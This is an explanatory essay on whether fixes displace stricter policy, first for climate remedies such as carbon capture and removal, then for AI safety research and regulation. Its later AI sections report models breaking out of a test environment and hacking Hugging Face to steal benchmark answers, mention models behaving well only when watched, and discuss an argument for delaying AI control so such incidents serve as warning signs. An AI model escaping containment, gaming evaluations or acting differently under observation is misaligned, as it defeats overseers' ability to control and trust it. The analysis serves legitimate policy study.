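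Most of the experiments on geoengineering found little or no fall in support for emissions cuts. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's first experiment suggests why. Everyone in it knew about the green default, but support for the tax was lower among those who could pass the default. People who read about geoengineering couldn't adopt it, so they had no easier option to choose instead. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's participants had no easier policy to pass either, but they learned that companies were already acting, which made the strict law seem less necessary.

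The remedies also differed. Enrolling households in a green electricity plan by default seems cheap and harmless, and a government could do it next year. Solar geoengineering seems drastic, so hearing about it may make people more worried about climate change and offset any complacency (a "clarion call" effect).

Having a choice can't be enough to cause displacement, since the Swiss participants chose a climate fund and still supported the law. But nobody presented the fund as a policy the country could adopt instead. Participants made a private investment and then considered the law separately, much as voters do in a referendum. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people to act as policymakers and consider both policies together. An experiment could test whether this difference is what matters by offering the same remedy to some people as a private purchase and to others as a government policy.

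If it is, surveys of voters may underestimate displacement inside governments. Voters usually judge one proposal at a time, while a minister drafting a climate plan has a list of options and can drop the most painful one before the public sees it.

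## Carbon capture, carbon removal and delay by governments and companies

Ministers and executives seldom take part in experiments, but their decisions to set targets, cancel projects and go to court are also evidence. This evidence may be more important than the experiments if Wagner is right that vested interests matter more than public opinion. Two climate remedies, carbon capture and carbon removal, have a long enough record to examine. Carbon capture traps carbon dioxide before it leaves a power plant or factory, and carbon removal takes it out of the air afterwards.

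### How models swap early cuts for later removal

Researchers typically use climate-economy models to find the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Suppose the budget is 800 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall in a straight line, they have to reach zero in 40 years. Now suppose people will remove 400 billion tonnes late in the century. They can then emit 1,200 billion tonnes in total, so the decline can take 60 years. But this slower path uses up the original budget after about 25 years, and from then on meeting the target depends on removal. If engineers discover in year 30 that removal doesn't work, emissions cuts alone can no longer meet the target.

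*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) used the same budget in a detailed model of the world's energy system. That budget gives about a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The cheapest path with removal available had emissions of 28.6 billion tonnes in 2030, but emissions had to fall to 12.1 billion tonnes if removal was unavailable.

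Removal was valuable in the model because meeting the target cost an average of about 1% of world output with it and 3% without it, and because cutting emissions by two-thirds in a decade would be extremely disruptive. But 2030 emissions on the path with removal also depended on how heavily the model discounted future costs. When the researchers lowered the discount rate from 5% to 1%, those emissions fell from 28.6 to 20.1 billion tonnes.

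McLaren describes this substitution in a model of the European Union. In the model, the EU reduced total emissions by 80% by 2050 by cutting transport emissions by 61% and building emissions by 87%. The modellers then added power stations that burn wood or crops and store the carbon dioxide underground. The EU could then meet the same target while cutting transport emissions by only 10% and building emissions by 36%. Almost 90% of the carbon that these power stations removed replaced cuts elsewhere. If nobody built the power stations, the EU would be left with a generation of cars and buildings that it couldn't quickly replace.

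### What if the removal never comes?

Grant and colleagues modelled a world in which large-scale carbon removal is always ten years away. In each decade, planners cut emissions less because they expect removal to be available in the next one, but it never arrives. Warming then exceeds the target by 0.2 to 0.3°C, depending on how strict the target was.

McLaren's worst case of up to 1.4°C is much higher because it combines several ways removal could lead to extra emissions. The table gives the estimates in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2100.

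| Source of extra carbon dioxide | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Removal replaces emissions cuts and then fails | 180 | 840 |
| Removal projects cause emissions of their own | 90 | 490 |
| People skip other cuts because they expect removal | 1,090 | 670 |
| Total | 1,360 | 2,000 |

The third row is smaller in the high case because removal has already replaced more of the planned cuts, which leaves fewer to skip.

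These figures rest on severe assumptions. The first row assumes that 70% of the expected removal replaces emissions cuts and that none of the removal ever works. For the third row, McLaren started with the cuts that would cost more than $100 a tonne, a price that promoters often promise for removal. He then subtracted the emissions that the budget allows or that removal should cover, and assumed that none of the remaining cuts are made. Even then, the extra warming would be 0.6 to 0.9°C if the climate responds to carbon dioxide in the way scientists consider most likely. It would reach 1.4°C only in the high case and with an unusually sensitive climate.

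McLaren estimated the potential scale of deterrence, not its likelihood, and Grant and colleagues assumed that planners would delay. Both therefore estimated how much is at risk if deterrence or delay occurs. These estimates can help in deciding how much protection is needed, but they aren't evidence that either has happened.

Grant and colleagues also calculated that if removal has a 20% chance of failing, emissions should fall to about 12 billion tonnes in 2030 to meet the 1.75°C target, roughly the same as with no removal at all. After a decade of slow cuts, the model could not meet the target without removal, so even a 20% chance of failure ruled out slow cuts. The result assumes that planners must meet the target whatever happens, but real governments often miss their targets.

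### Evidence from net-zero plans

In 2023 Wim Carton and colleagues reviewed research on whether carbon removal is already delaying emissions cuts. They found that researchers commonly recognize that models replace cuts with removal, but disagree about whether this happens in the real world. Researchers disagree partly because some look for changes in individuals' attitudes, while others examine which industries and governments gain from promises of removal. Carton and colleagues favour the second approach because the first leaves out the interests that shape policy. They are right about that omission, but showing that an industry would gain from delay doesn't show how much delay it obtained.

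Many governments plan to use carbon removal. By November 2025, most countries that had filed plans with net-zero goals were relying on removal to reach them or planning to overshoot, according to *Scientists who popularized carbon capture have warning about it*. Möllersten and Obersteiner, two of the scientists behind power stations that burn plants and store the carbon, originally proposed them to lower the concentration of carbon dioxide already in the air.

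The amounts of removal in these plans are not large by the standards of the models. Holly Jean Buck and colleagues found in 2023 that industrial countries' long-term plans relied on removal to balance remaining emissions equal to about 18% of the current level. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, report a similar division in global scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement's goal, where emissions cuts account for at least 80% of the progress to net zero. They also found that countries' pledges add up to about 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year by 2050, less than half the amount in the most ambitious scenarios.

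The larger problem is that planned carbon removal may not be delivered. Nearly all of today's removal, about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, comes from forests and other long-established methods. Newer methods remove about 2 million tonnes a year, and companies have recently built only 20% of the capacity they planned. A country that emits more today because it expects newer methods to work is taking a considerable risk, though its plan alone doesn't show whether it would have cut emissions more without that expectation.

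Case studies give more direct evidence about decisions by governments and companies. Markusson, Buck and colleagues (2024) introduce a set of European case studies in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*. In Denmark, for example, officials and businesses gave biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil, a large role in climate policy. One of the studies argues that this helped justify the country's intensive livestock farming, even though producers may struggle to make enough biochar.

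But Denmark also provides evidence against displacement. In 2024 its government agreed with farming and environmental groups on the world's first tax on greenhouse gases from livestock, due to begin in 2030. The deal also included subsidies for biochar. The subsidies may have made the tax easier for farmers to accept, or farmers may have used the promise of biochar to negotiate a lower tax. Either way, the promise of biochar did not prevent a stringent policy on farming.

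Oil companies have the clearest reason to want carbon removal instead of emissions cuts. *How are oil and gas firms integrating carbon dioxide removal into their climate strategies?* (Lamb, Low and colleagues, 2025) covers the annual reports and sustainability documents of 12 firms that produce about a quarter of the world's oil and gas. All 12 had at least nominal net-zero targets but were vague about how they would scale up removal. Some kept expanding their main business while promoting machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. In 2023 the chief executive of Occidental, one of the 12, said this technology would give the industry "a license to continue to operate" for decades.

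That remark is good evidence of motive, but the evidence of an effect on oil production is weaker, since companies were expanding it long before they took an interest in removal. A related worry is that companies buy carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions cuts or removal elsewhere, instead of cutting their own emissions. Niklas Stolz and Benedict Probst studied 89 large companies and concluded in 2025 that offsets played a negligible role in the companies' climate strategies. Most offsets represent avoided emissions, not removal, but the study still counts against the idea that companies usually cut less because they can buy a substitute.

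### The record of carbon capture

Carbon capture has a longer history of large promises, especially for coal power.

| Programme or plant | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to 12 demonstration power plants by 2015 | None operated at full scale |
| Britain | Competitions for a full-scale plant, launched in 2007 and 2012 | Ministers cancelled them in 2011 and 2015 |
| FutureGen, Illinois | A nearly emission-free coal plant, announced in 2003 | The government withdrew support in 2008, revived the project, and gave up in 2015 |
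| Kemper, Mississippi | A new coal plant that would capture 65% of its carbon dioxide | It cost about $7.5 billion, and its owner abandoned coal and carbon capture in 2017 |
| Petra Nova, Texas | Capture of 1.4 million tonnes a year at an existing coal plant | It started in 2017, stopped in 2020 when oil prices fell, and restarted in 2023 |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal spending for Congress, reported in 2021 that the Department of Energy had spent $684 million on eight coal carbon capture projects, of which only Petra Nova had ever operated. Tsimafei Kazlou and colleagues calculated in 2024 that companies had failed to build almost 90% of the carbon capture capacity planned in the wave of projects from about 2005 to 2015.

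Capture has done better in some other industries. Two of the three industrial projects that the Department of Energy supported began operating. In 2025 a cement works at Brevik, Norway, began capturing about 400,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of its emissions. Cement-making releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel, so a cement company has fewer alternatives than an electricity company, which can build wind turbines.

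Weak regulation helps to explain the failures of carbon capture at power plants. Capturing carbon dioxide costs money and earns nothing unless someone buys the gas. European planners had expected a rising carbon price to pay for it, but the price collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and stayed low for years. European auditors later listed the low price among the reasons the demonstration programme failed. In this case the lack of a stringent policy held back the fix, which is the reverse of displacement, where a fix weakens support for stringent policy.

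In the United States, oil companies have usually bought the captured carbon dioxide and pumped it into old fields to force out more oil. Petra Nova depended on this business, so a fall in oil prices stopped it. By McLaren's figures, producing each extra barrel stores about 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide but leads to the release of 430 to 570 kilograms. Some of that oil would probably replace oil from other fields, so total emissions rise by less than these figures suggest, but the increase could still cancel much of the benefit.

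### Carbon capture as a defence of coal

The promise of carbon capture could help coal companies before anyone had built the equipment. In 2006 the energy company E.ON applied to build a coal power station at Kingsnorth in south-east England and described it as "capture ready", meaning that the company could add capture equipment later. Duke Energy promoted its Edwardsport coal plant in Indiana in similar terms. Edwardsport opened in 2013 and has not captured its carbon dioxide.

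A 2009 European directive required companies planning a large new power plant to assess whether carbon capture would be feasible. If it was, they had to leave space for the equipment, but they didn't have to install it. A rule like this lets a government claim to have dealt with emissions that will continue for decades.

Britain went further in April 2009, when ministers announced that any new coal plant would have to capture carbon dioxide from part of its output from the start. E.ON postponed its planned coal plant at Kingsnorth that October, blaming the recession, and later dropped it. Nobody has since built a new coal power station in Britain. Demand for electricity was falling and campaigners had fought the project for years, so the new condition may not have been decisive. But under it, a company could no longer get permission for an ordinary coal plant by promising to add capture later.

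American coal companies used the same promise in national politics. Their trade group, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising around the 2008 election. It then opposed the 2009 Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions, even though the bill offered tens of billions of dollars for carbon capture.

That money also won votes for the cap. Rick Boucher, a Democrat from a coal-mining district in Virginia, negotiated much of the support for carbon capture and then voted for the bill. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 212, so four switched votes would have defeated it. The Senate never passed it. Promises of carbon capture thus gave politicians from coal districts a reason to accept regulation, even though the industry also used them to argue against it.

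### A strict rule that depended on carbon capture

In April 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Existing coal plants meant to run beyond 2038 had to cut their emissions rate by about 88% by 2032, the cut they would achieve by capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide. New gas plants that run much of the time faced a limit also based on carbon capture.

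The EPA could not lawfully have set such a strict limit without carbon capture. The Clean Air Act requires it to base these limits on the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated". In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not base them on a general shift from coal to cleaner sources, so it needed a measure that an individual plant could take. For coal plants due to close between 2032 and 2038, the EPA based its limit on burning some gas alongside the coal, which reduces the emissions rate by only 16%. Without carbon capture, the limit for every coal plant might have been about that weak.

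Once it seemed that carbon capture might become compulsory, much of the power industry argued that it wasn't ready. America's Power, as the coal trade group behind the 2008 advertising is now called, opposed the rule. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents large electricity companies, said that capture was not yet ready for use across the industry. The EPA's main examples of working plants were Petra Nova and Boundary Dam, a Canadian coal plant that has captured carbon dioxide since 2014. Opponents could point to Petra Nova's shutdown and Boundary Dam's missed targets.

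Opponents asked the courts to suspend the rule while they challenged it. A federal appeals court refused in July 2024, saying the opponents were unlikely to win their argument that capture had not been adequately demonstrated. The Supreme Court also declined to suspend the rule that October. But in June 2025 the EPA, under a new president, proposed to repeal the rule, years before any plant would have had to comply.

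The new administration mainly argued that power plants' greenhouse gases did not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. That argument would rule out any limit on them, so a rule based on another technology would probably have been just as vulnerable. As a fallback, the EPA proposed repealing only the main requirements for existing coal plants and the capture-based limits for new gas plants, partly on the grounds that capturing 90% of emissions had not been adequately demonstrated. A law that depends on a technical fix is therefore vulnerable to repeal if the fix has a poor record.

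### What would have happened without the promise?

If nobody had proposed carbon capture, Britain might have rejected Kingsnorth sooner, or it might have approved an ordinary coal plant. Internal documents can help show what a company wanted, but not what a minister would have done without the promise of carbon capture. Lamb and colleagues, for example, cite research that found oil and gas firms publicly promoted carbon capture and asked governments to pay for it, while privately regarding it as unprofitable and investing only a little in case a market developed.

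On Grant and colleagues' path with carbon removal, emissions fall by about a quarter during the 2020s, but Edwards and colleagues report that actual emissions have kept growing. This suggests that the substitution in the models is not the only cause of delay. The promise of removal may have led governments to delay more than the models would justify, as the third row of McLaren's table contemplates. But governments also had many other reasons to delay, including fuel prices, jobs and opposition from voters.

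If promises of carbon removal have been displacing emissions cuts, a government that gives up on removal should come under pressure to cut more. The World Resources Institute's *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*, however, reports that US federal officials recently cancelled or paused several planned centres for capturing carbon dioxide from the air while halting or reversing almost all other federal climate policy. The administration treated removal and emissions cuts as parts of the same climate policy and rejected both. But it was unusually hostile to climate action, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how undecided governments would act.

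Markusson and colleagues argue that deterrence is too entangled with the wider economy for researchers to isolate it. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to disprove. More usefully, they suggest comparing deterrence with other causes of delay. If carbon removal accounts for only a small part of the delay, discouraging it would do little to speed up emissions cuts and could leave the world without a technology it needs.

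### Separate targets and other safeguards

The mildest safeguard is more precise language. *Beyond ‘doing both’* arranges common statements about removal from vague to precise. At the vague end, a company compares the atmosphere to an overflowing bath and says that we should both turn off the tap and unplug the drain, without saying how much each would help. A better statement puts emissions cuts first. The most useful ones give removal only a small role and specify which emissions have to fall and by when. One example is a call to end the use of coal without carbon capture by 2050 and to reduce the use of oil, and of gas without carbon capture, by 60 to 90%. The paper acknowledges that careful wording can't prevent deterrence by itself, and a company that profits from vagueness has little reason to adopt it.

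Governments can also restrict which removals count against which emissions. Carbon Gap (2023) recommends that only permanent storage should count against emissions from fossil fuels. A forest planted to balance emissions from coal may burn down within decades. This rule would make removal a more reliable substitute for cutting emissions. It would also make removal more expensive, so companies would have less reason to choose it.

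If governments set separate targets for cutting emissions and removing carbon, removing an extra tonne would no longer entitle them to emit an extra one. In *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend making both targets compulsory at the same time and starting removal soon.

Grant and colleagues' model gives an idea of what separate targets for emissions cuts and removal could achieve. In it, the world cut emissions as if removal would never work, then added removal when it did. Warming at the end of the century was about 1.2°C instead of 1.75°C, but total costs were about 20% higher than on the already expensive path without removal. Separate targets protect against removal failing, but if removal turns out to be cheap and reliable, they can waste money by requiring some costly cuts that removal could have replaced.

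A few laws already partly separate emissions cuts from carbon removal. The EU must reduce its net emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but only 225 million tonnes of removal can count towards that goal, so most of the reduction has to come from cuts. Sweden and California both aim for net zero by 2045 and require emissions themselves to fall by at least 85% from their 1990 level. None of these limits requires a particular amount of engineered removal.

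At the end of 2025, no G20 country had a legally binding numerical target specifically for carbon removal, according to Edwards and colleagues. The EU has the nearest equivalent, a target for its forests, soils and other land to absorb a net 310 million tonnes a year by 2030. The European Environment Agency thinks the EU is very unlikely to meet it. A separate target can keep a shortfall in removal visible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone plants and protects the forests.

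In the EU's carbon market, companies need an allowance for each tonne they emit. The World Resources Institute reports that the European Commission's latest plan would auction 250 million allowances and spend the proceeds on permanent carbon removal. Environmental groups object that this would let removal replace emissions cuts. If an allowance sold for €80 and removal cost €200 a tonne, the auction would raise €20 billion, enough to remove 100 million tonnes, while the buyers could emit 250 million. The removal would be a clear gain if the allowances came from within the existing limit on emissions, but if they were extra, the plan would add a net 150 million tonnes to the air. The European Parliament and member states can still change the proposal.

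## Arguments about AI safety research and regulation

Climate campaigners worry that promises of carbon removal let governments and companies put off emissions cuts. Some people concerned about AI now have similar doubts about AI safety work, the technical research and engineering meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Most of their arguments are about how AI developers will respond to better safety methods, and could be right even if no voter or legislator changed their mind about regulation. The argument about warning signs is mainly about political support, so it comes closest to policy displacement.

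### Trading safety for capability

A lab with better safety methods may release a more powerful system than it otherwise would. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes the models more reliable and may also make labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. This would be risk compensation, which Peltzman claimed to have found among drivers. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell uses a simple model to show that risk compensation can leave people in more danger than before.

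In the model, a lab chooses a level of capability *C*, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely people use it. *S* is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the lab values at zero, or turns out to be safe, which the lab values at *C* + *k*. The constant *k* is how much the lab values life without AI over the catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls as capability increases and rises with safety work. The lab therefore picks the *C* that maximizes

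(*C* + *k*)e^(−*C*/*S*).

Each small increase in capability makes survival more valuable to the lab, in proportion to 1/(*C* + *k*), but less likely, in proportion to 1/*S*. The lab adds capability until these two effects are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, it builds nothing. Substituting *C* = *S* − *k* into the formula for survival gives e^(*k*/*S* − 1), which falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive.

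The table shows the results when *k* is 1. The last two columns add a limit of 3 on how much capability is worth having.

| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |
| 32 | 31 | 38% | 3 | 91% |

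The lab is acting sensibly. As safety work goes from 1 to 4, the expected value of its best choice rises from 1 to about 1.9, because the extra capability outweighs the extra danger. But other people may value that trade differently. If the public gains as much from capability as the lab does but values life without AI at 10 instead of 1, the same change lowers the public's expected value from 10 to about 6.1.

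Aviation shows why a limit on the benefits reverses the result. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later ones made each flight much safer because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly. Even flying as fast and carelessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money. In the table, the lab likewise gains nothing from capability beyond 3, so all further safety work raises the chance of survival.

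Whether AI safety work backfires in this way depends on how much labs are holding back. One reader argued in reply to the post that labs aren't showing "meaningful restraint" and that safety work is straightforwardly good if they would go nearly as fast without it. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought this could change once labs can build systems that offer enormous benefits along with large risks. Trammell also expects risk compensation to be only partial in most fields, in part because it takes time, and a safety method protects people until capability catches up.

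The model also suggests that safety work is better directed at moderately capable systems that a lab was going to release anyway than at the most powerful ones, because this gives the lab less reason to build something more dangerous. A legal limit on capability can have the same effect as a natural one. If the law capped capability at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78% instead of lowering it to 47%. On this view, strict regulation makes safety research more valuable, and safety research without regulation is risky.

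### How much would racing labs give back?

Trammell models a single lab, while Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gains from being first but takes into account only part of the risk that its own speed adds. Gan's starting scenario assumes a 75% chance that labs racing at full speed cause a catastrophe, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the risk.

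Suppose safety research became 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. With larger improvements in safety research, their response would cancel up to about a third of the reduction in risk. That is far less than the complete reversal that is possible in Trammell's model.

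In Gan's model, a common rule on speed reduces the risk much more. If it stretched the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69, the risk would fall to about 6%. A milder rule that allowed a delay of at most 12 months would lower the risk to 47%.

These figures show roughly how much policy displacement would cancel the benefit of better safety research. If the stricter rule had a 30% chance of passing, the research would still reduce the overall risk unless it lowered that chance by more than about 11 percentage points. If the labs did not race faster, this threshold would be about 15 points. If only the milder rule had a 30% chance of passing, the research would leave the overall risk about the same even if it reduced that chance to zero.

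### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a related problem in which a lab's only choice is whether to release a system. The lab withholds a very unsafe system out of self-interest, because a catastrophe would ruin the lab too. Releasing a very safe system is good for everyone. Systems between these extremes are in a "dangerous valley", where they are safe enough for the lab to release but not safe enough for society.

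The valley exists because a lab bears only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a lab would earn $10 billion from a system but lose $50 billion, its entire value, if the system caused a catastrophe. It will release the system if the risk is below 20%. Society would gain $30 billion from the system and lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, so releasing it is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 3%. Research that lowers the risk from 30% to 10% therefore does harm, because the lab then releases a system with an expected cost to society of $100 billion and a benefit of $30 billion. Further research that lowers the risk to 1% turns that loss into a net gain of $20 billion.

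*When is AI safety research harmful* makes the same argument but adds that labs may misjudge the risk in either direction. If a lab is about to release a very powerful system, the world has probably not had many major AI catastrophes, so the people in charge may underestimate the risk. But people are often very cautious about their own safety, and the post doesn't settle which tendency is stronger. If labs overestimate the risk, the valley is narrower than in the example, because they hold back some systems they would release if they judged it correctly.

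The dangerous valley is a reason both to worry about safety work and to do more of it. In the example, stopping at a 10% risk leaves things worse than before, but reaching 1% leaves them better. However, a lab can't always tell where it is in the valley, and a competitor may release its own system while the lab is still working. Guest and colleagues recommend a licensing system in which a regulator could block releases that pose more risk than society accepts. They also want labs to guard their models against theft, so that a reckless group can't release a system its developer held back. With these protections, they expect alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, to be highly beneficial.

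The valley mainly concerns a firm's release decision, but Guest and colleagues point out that anyone who influences it can make the same mistake. If regulators or the public also ignored part of the harm, perhaps because it would fall on other countries, safer technology could lead them to permit a release too early. A licensing requirement would not prevent this if the regulator's own risk threshold were too high.

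### When only careful labs adopt safeguards

Safety research can also put the labs that take it seriously at a disadvantage. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) argues that it can therefore increase "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The argument rests on four premises:

- Labs with more capable systems improve them faster, because those systems help with research and attract investment.
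- Careful labs develop their systems more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong advocacy for regulation, careful labs will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

Suppose a careful lab spends 5% of its working time on safety checks. After 20 months, it is one month behind a lab that does no checks. If researchers persuade it to adopt more tests and the share rises to 20%, it will be four months behind over the same period. The lab without checks may then attract more investors and use its better models to pull further ahead. The post concludes that when regulation is weak, strong safety research could be worse than weak safety research, although strong research with strong regulation would be best.

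The post calls its second premise, that caution slows a lab down, "perhaps the weakest". Research can lead to more tests, but it can also make them cheaper. Customers who worry about leaked data may prefer a careful lab, and a reckless one may lose months recovering from an accident. The post replies that investors don't seem to be pushing for safety and that a dangerous system might hide its faults until it was too late. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that caution slows a lab down much.

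Gan's model suggests that a delay of a few months would hurt a lab's commercial prospects less than one might expect. Under its assumptions about the value of a head start, if a lab fell from one month to four months behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning the commercial prize would drop from about 32% to 27%. The loss would be larger if an early lead made it easier to get further ahead. When one lab in the model slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others also slow down, but not nearly as much. One lab's caution therefore reduces the total risk, but by much less than a common rule would.

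Careful labs might also become less careful once they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race and let them choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Being behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. If real labs behave similarly, a careful lab may drop a safeguard that makes it lose its lead. But players in an experiment have no employees, customers or reputation to lose, so the size of this effect in industry is uncertain.

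Uneven adoption concerns firms' behaviour and could even strengthen political support for regulation. A lab that already pays for expensive tests has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay too. Governments could also reduce that lab's competitive disadvantage directly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models a race between developers, finds that if one developer cares much more about safety than the others, subsidizing it can be the best way to improve safety, though this depends partly on how the developers' separate risks combine. The post's own recommendation is more advocacy for regulation, ideally without cutting research.

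### Rules for the wrong firms

Even regulation can make a product less safe if the rules are weak and cover only some of the firms involved. Many AI products come from two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it, for instance into a tool for doctors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens if the rules apply only to the second company.

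In the simplest version, the model builder makes the product somewhat safe and the app developer can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the added safety quadruples the cost. The table shows an example from the paper, assuming the companies split the revenue equally.

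| Rule | Safety added by model builder | Safety added by app developer | Final safety | Model builder's profit | App developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| App developer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model builder must reach 0.5 and app developer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the final product has a safety level of 0.50. A rule that requires the app developer to reach 0.49 lowers it to 0.49. The model builder adds no safety because it knows the app developer will have to meet the requirement, and the app developer does just enough to comply. The app developer still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market.

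This can happen only if the required level is below what the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, a rule with this effect always exists as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. The effect is a form of crowding out, because one company's legal duty replaces another's voluntary effort.

When the rules cover both companies, safety and the companies' combined revenues double, and each company makes more profit than it would without regulation. They couldn't achieve this by simply promising each other to work on safety, because each gets only half of the extra revenue from its own effort and would be tempted to do less than it had agreed. The rules remove that temptation. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some firms ask governments to regulate them.

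The profits in the table also suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that a large lab could sincerely call for regulation while lobbying for rules that apply mainly to its customers. The model builder earns 0.245 under the weak rule on app developers and 0.25 under strict rules for both, so it has little reason to prefer the strict rules. This is an inference from one example, and the model also assumes that buyers can recognize safety and will pay for it. They may do so when safety means fewer wrong answers from a medical tool, but they are much less likely to pay to reduce a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

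### Doing work that labs would have done anyway

Outside researchers can have the same effect as the app developer by taking over work that a lab would have done itself. Labs have commercial reasons to prevent some harms, since accidents damage their reputation and can lead to lawsuits. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a September 2026 post, argues that a lab will fund safety work until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than another dollar spent on capability. If a charity then does $20 million of the same work, the lab can spend its own $20 million on making its models more powerful instead.

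This would count as crowding out protective effort even if nobody's political views changed. The argument applies best to work that a lab could sell or use within months, such as training current models to avoid harmful actions. Guest and colleagues make a similar point about research that mostly makes AI more useful. The argument applies much less to research on future catastrophes that no customer is paying to prevent. According to the post, it also matters who does the work, because a researcher who cares about catastrophic risk is less likely to settle for a model that only does well on a test.

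### Fewer warning signs

The post's second argument is that societies learn AI is dangerous through warning signs, which are visible failures or near misses that raise concern about a technology. Warning signs lead companies, governments and the public to put more effort into safety, and that effort leads to fewer warning signs. Concern then fades and people make less effort. The post compares this to lighting a fire in a room with a thermostat: the heating turns down, and the room ends up at much the same temperature.

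Researchers who prevent visible failures may therefore be replacing effort that those failures would have prompted. The post argues that their work could even be "a bit harmful" if large warning signs are the best hope for an international treaty. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a benchmark (Platformer, *A big week for AI denialism*). According to the post, this made companies more willing to invest in safety, and further incidents could lead governments to act.

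The post's advice depends on how powerful AI systems have become. While they are too weak to take over the world, it would be better, according to the post, if labs did not yet use "AI control", meaning measures that stop a system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Once systems could take over without such measures, labs should have them in place. In a final phase, control would no longer be enough, and only systems that share human goals or accept correction would be safe. The objection does not apply to research that leaves today's failures just as visible, such as ambitious work on future systems and ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty.

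Guest and colleagues had described a similar danger in 2023 as a "false sense of security", which they treat separately from the dangerous valley. If safety methods work well on current systems but fail on more capable ones, people who have seen only the current systems could conclude that AI is generally safe and needs no regulation. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been fortunate that Microsoft didn't do more to correct its erratic Bing chatbot, because the chatbot's behaviour drew attention to the problem without doing much harm. Labs can also deliberately mislead people by funding work that makes the labs look responsible but does little to reduce the risk.

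The thermostat argument has several weaknesses. It needs incidents that are large enough to change policy but small enough to survive, and nobody can control how large an incident becomes. The hoped-for incident in the post is something like the Hugging Face attack, but with AI systems also copying themselves elsewhere and hacking more data centres before people contain them. If each such incident had a 2% chance of getting out of control, the chance of at least one in five doing so would be almost 10%. Labs would also have to know when to switch on their control measures, and the post says it is unclear how long those take to introduce and when labs should start.

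Incidents don't reliably lead to good laws either. The Bhopal disaster prompted the chemical industry to set up a voluntary programme that could make regulation look less necessary. Alarming news about the ozone layer did more good, partly because governments already had a treaty they could tighten. The post acknowledges this problem and recommends funding policy advocacy so that a plan is ready when an incident occurs. It also accepts that small failures might prompt enough safety work to prevent larger ones, so it calls the harm from preventing small failures slight.

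The case against preventing warning signs is strongest when researchers remove the visible failures but not the underlying danger, for example by training a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. A lab can help people judge the remaining danger by publishing the failures it caught before release and saying whether it expects the same methods to work on more powerful systems.

### Is an early failure better than a late one?

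Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a more radical version of the argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so she would fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. Likewise, if AI systems are sure to fail at some point and become more dangerous as they become more powerful, safety measures that delay the first failure could make it worse.

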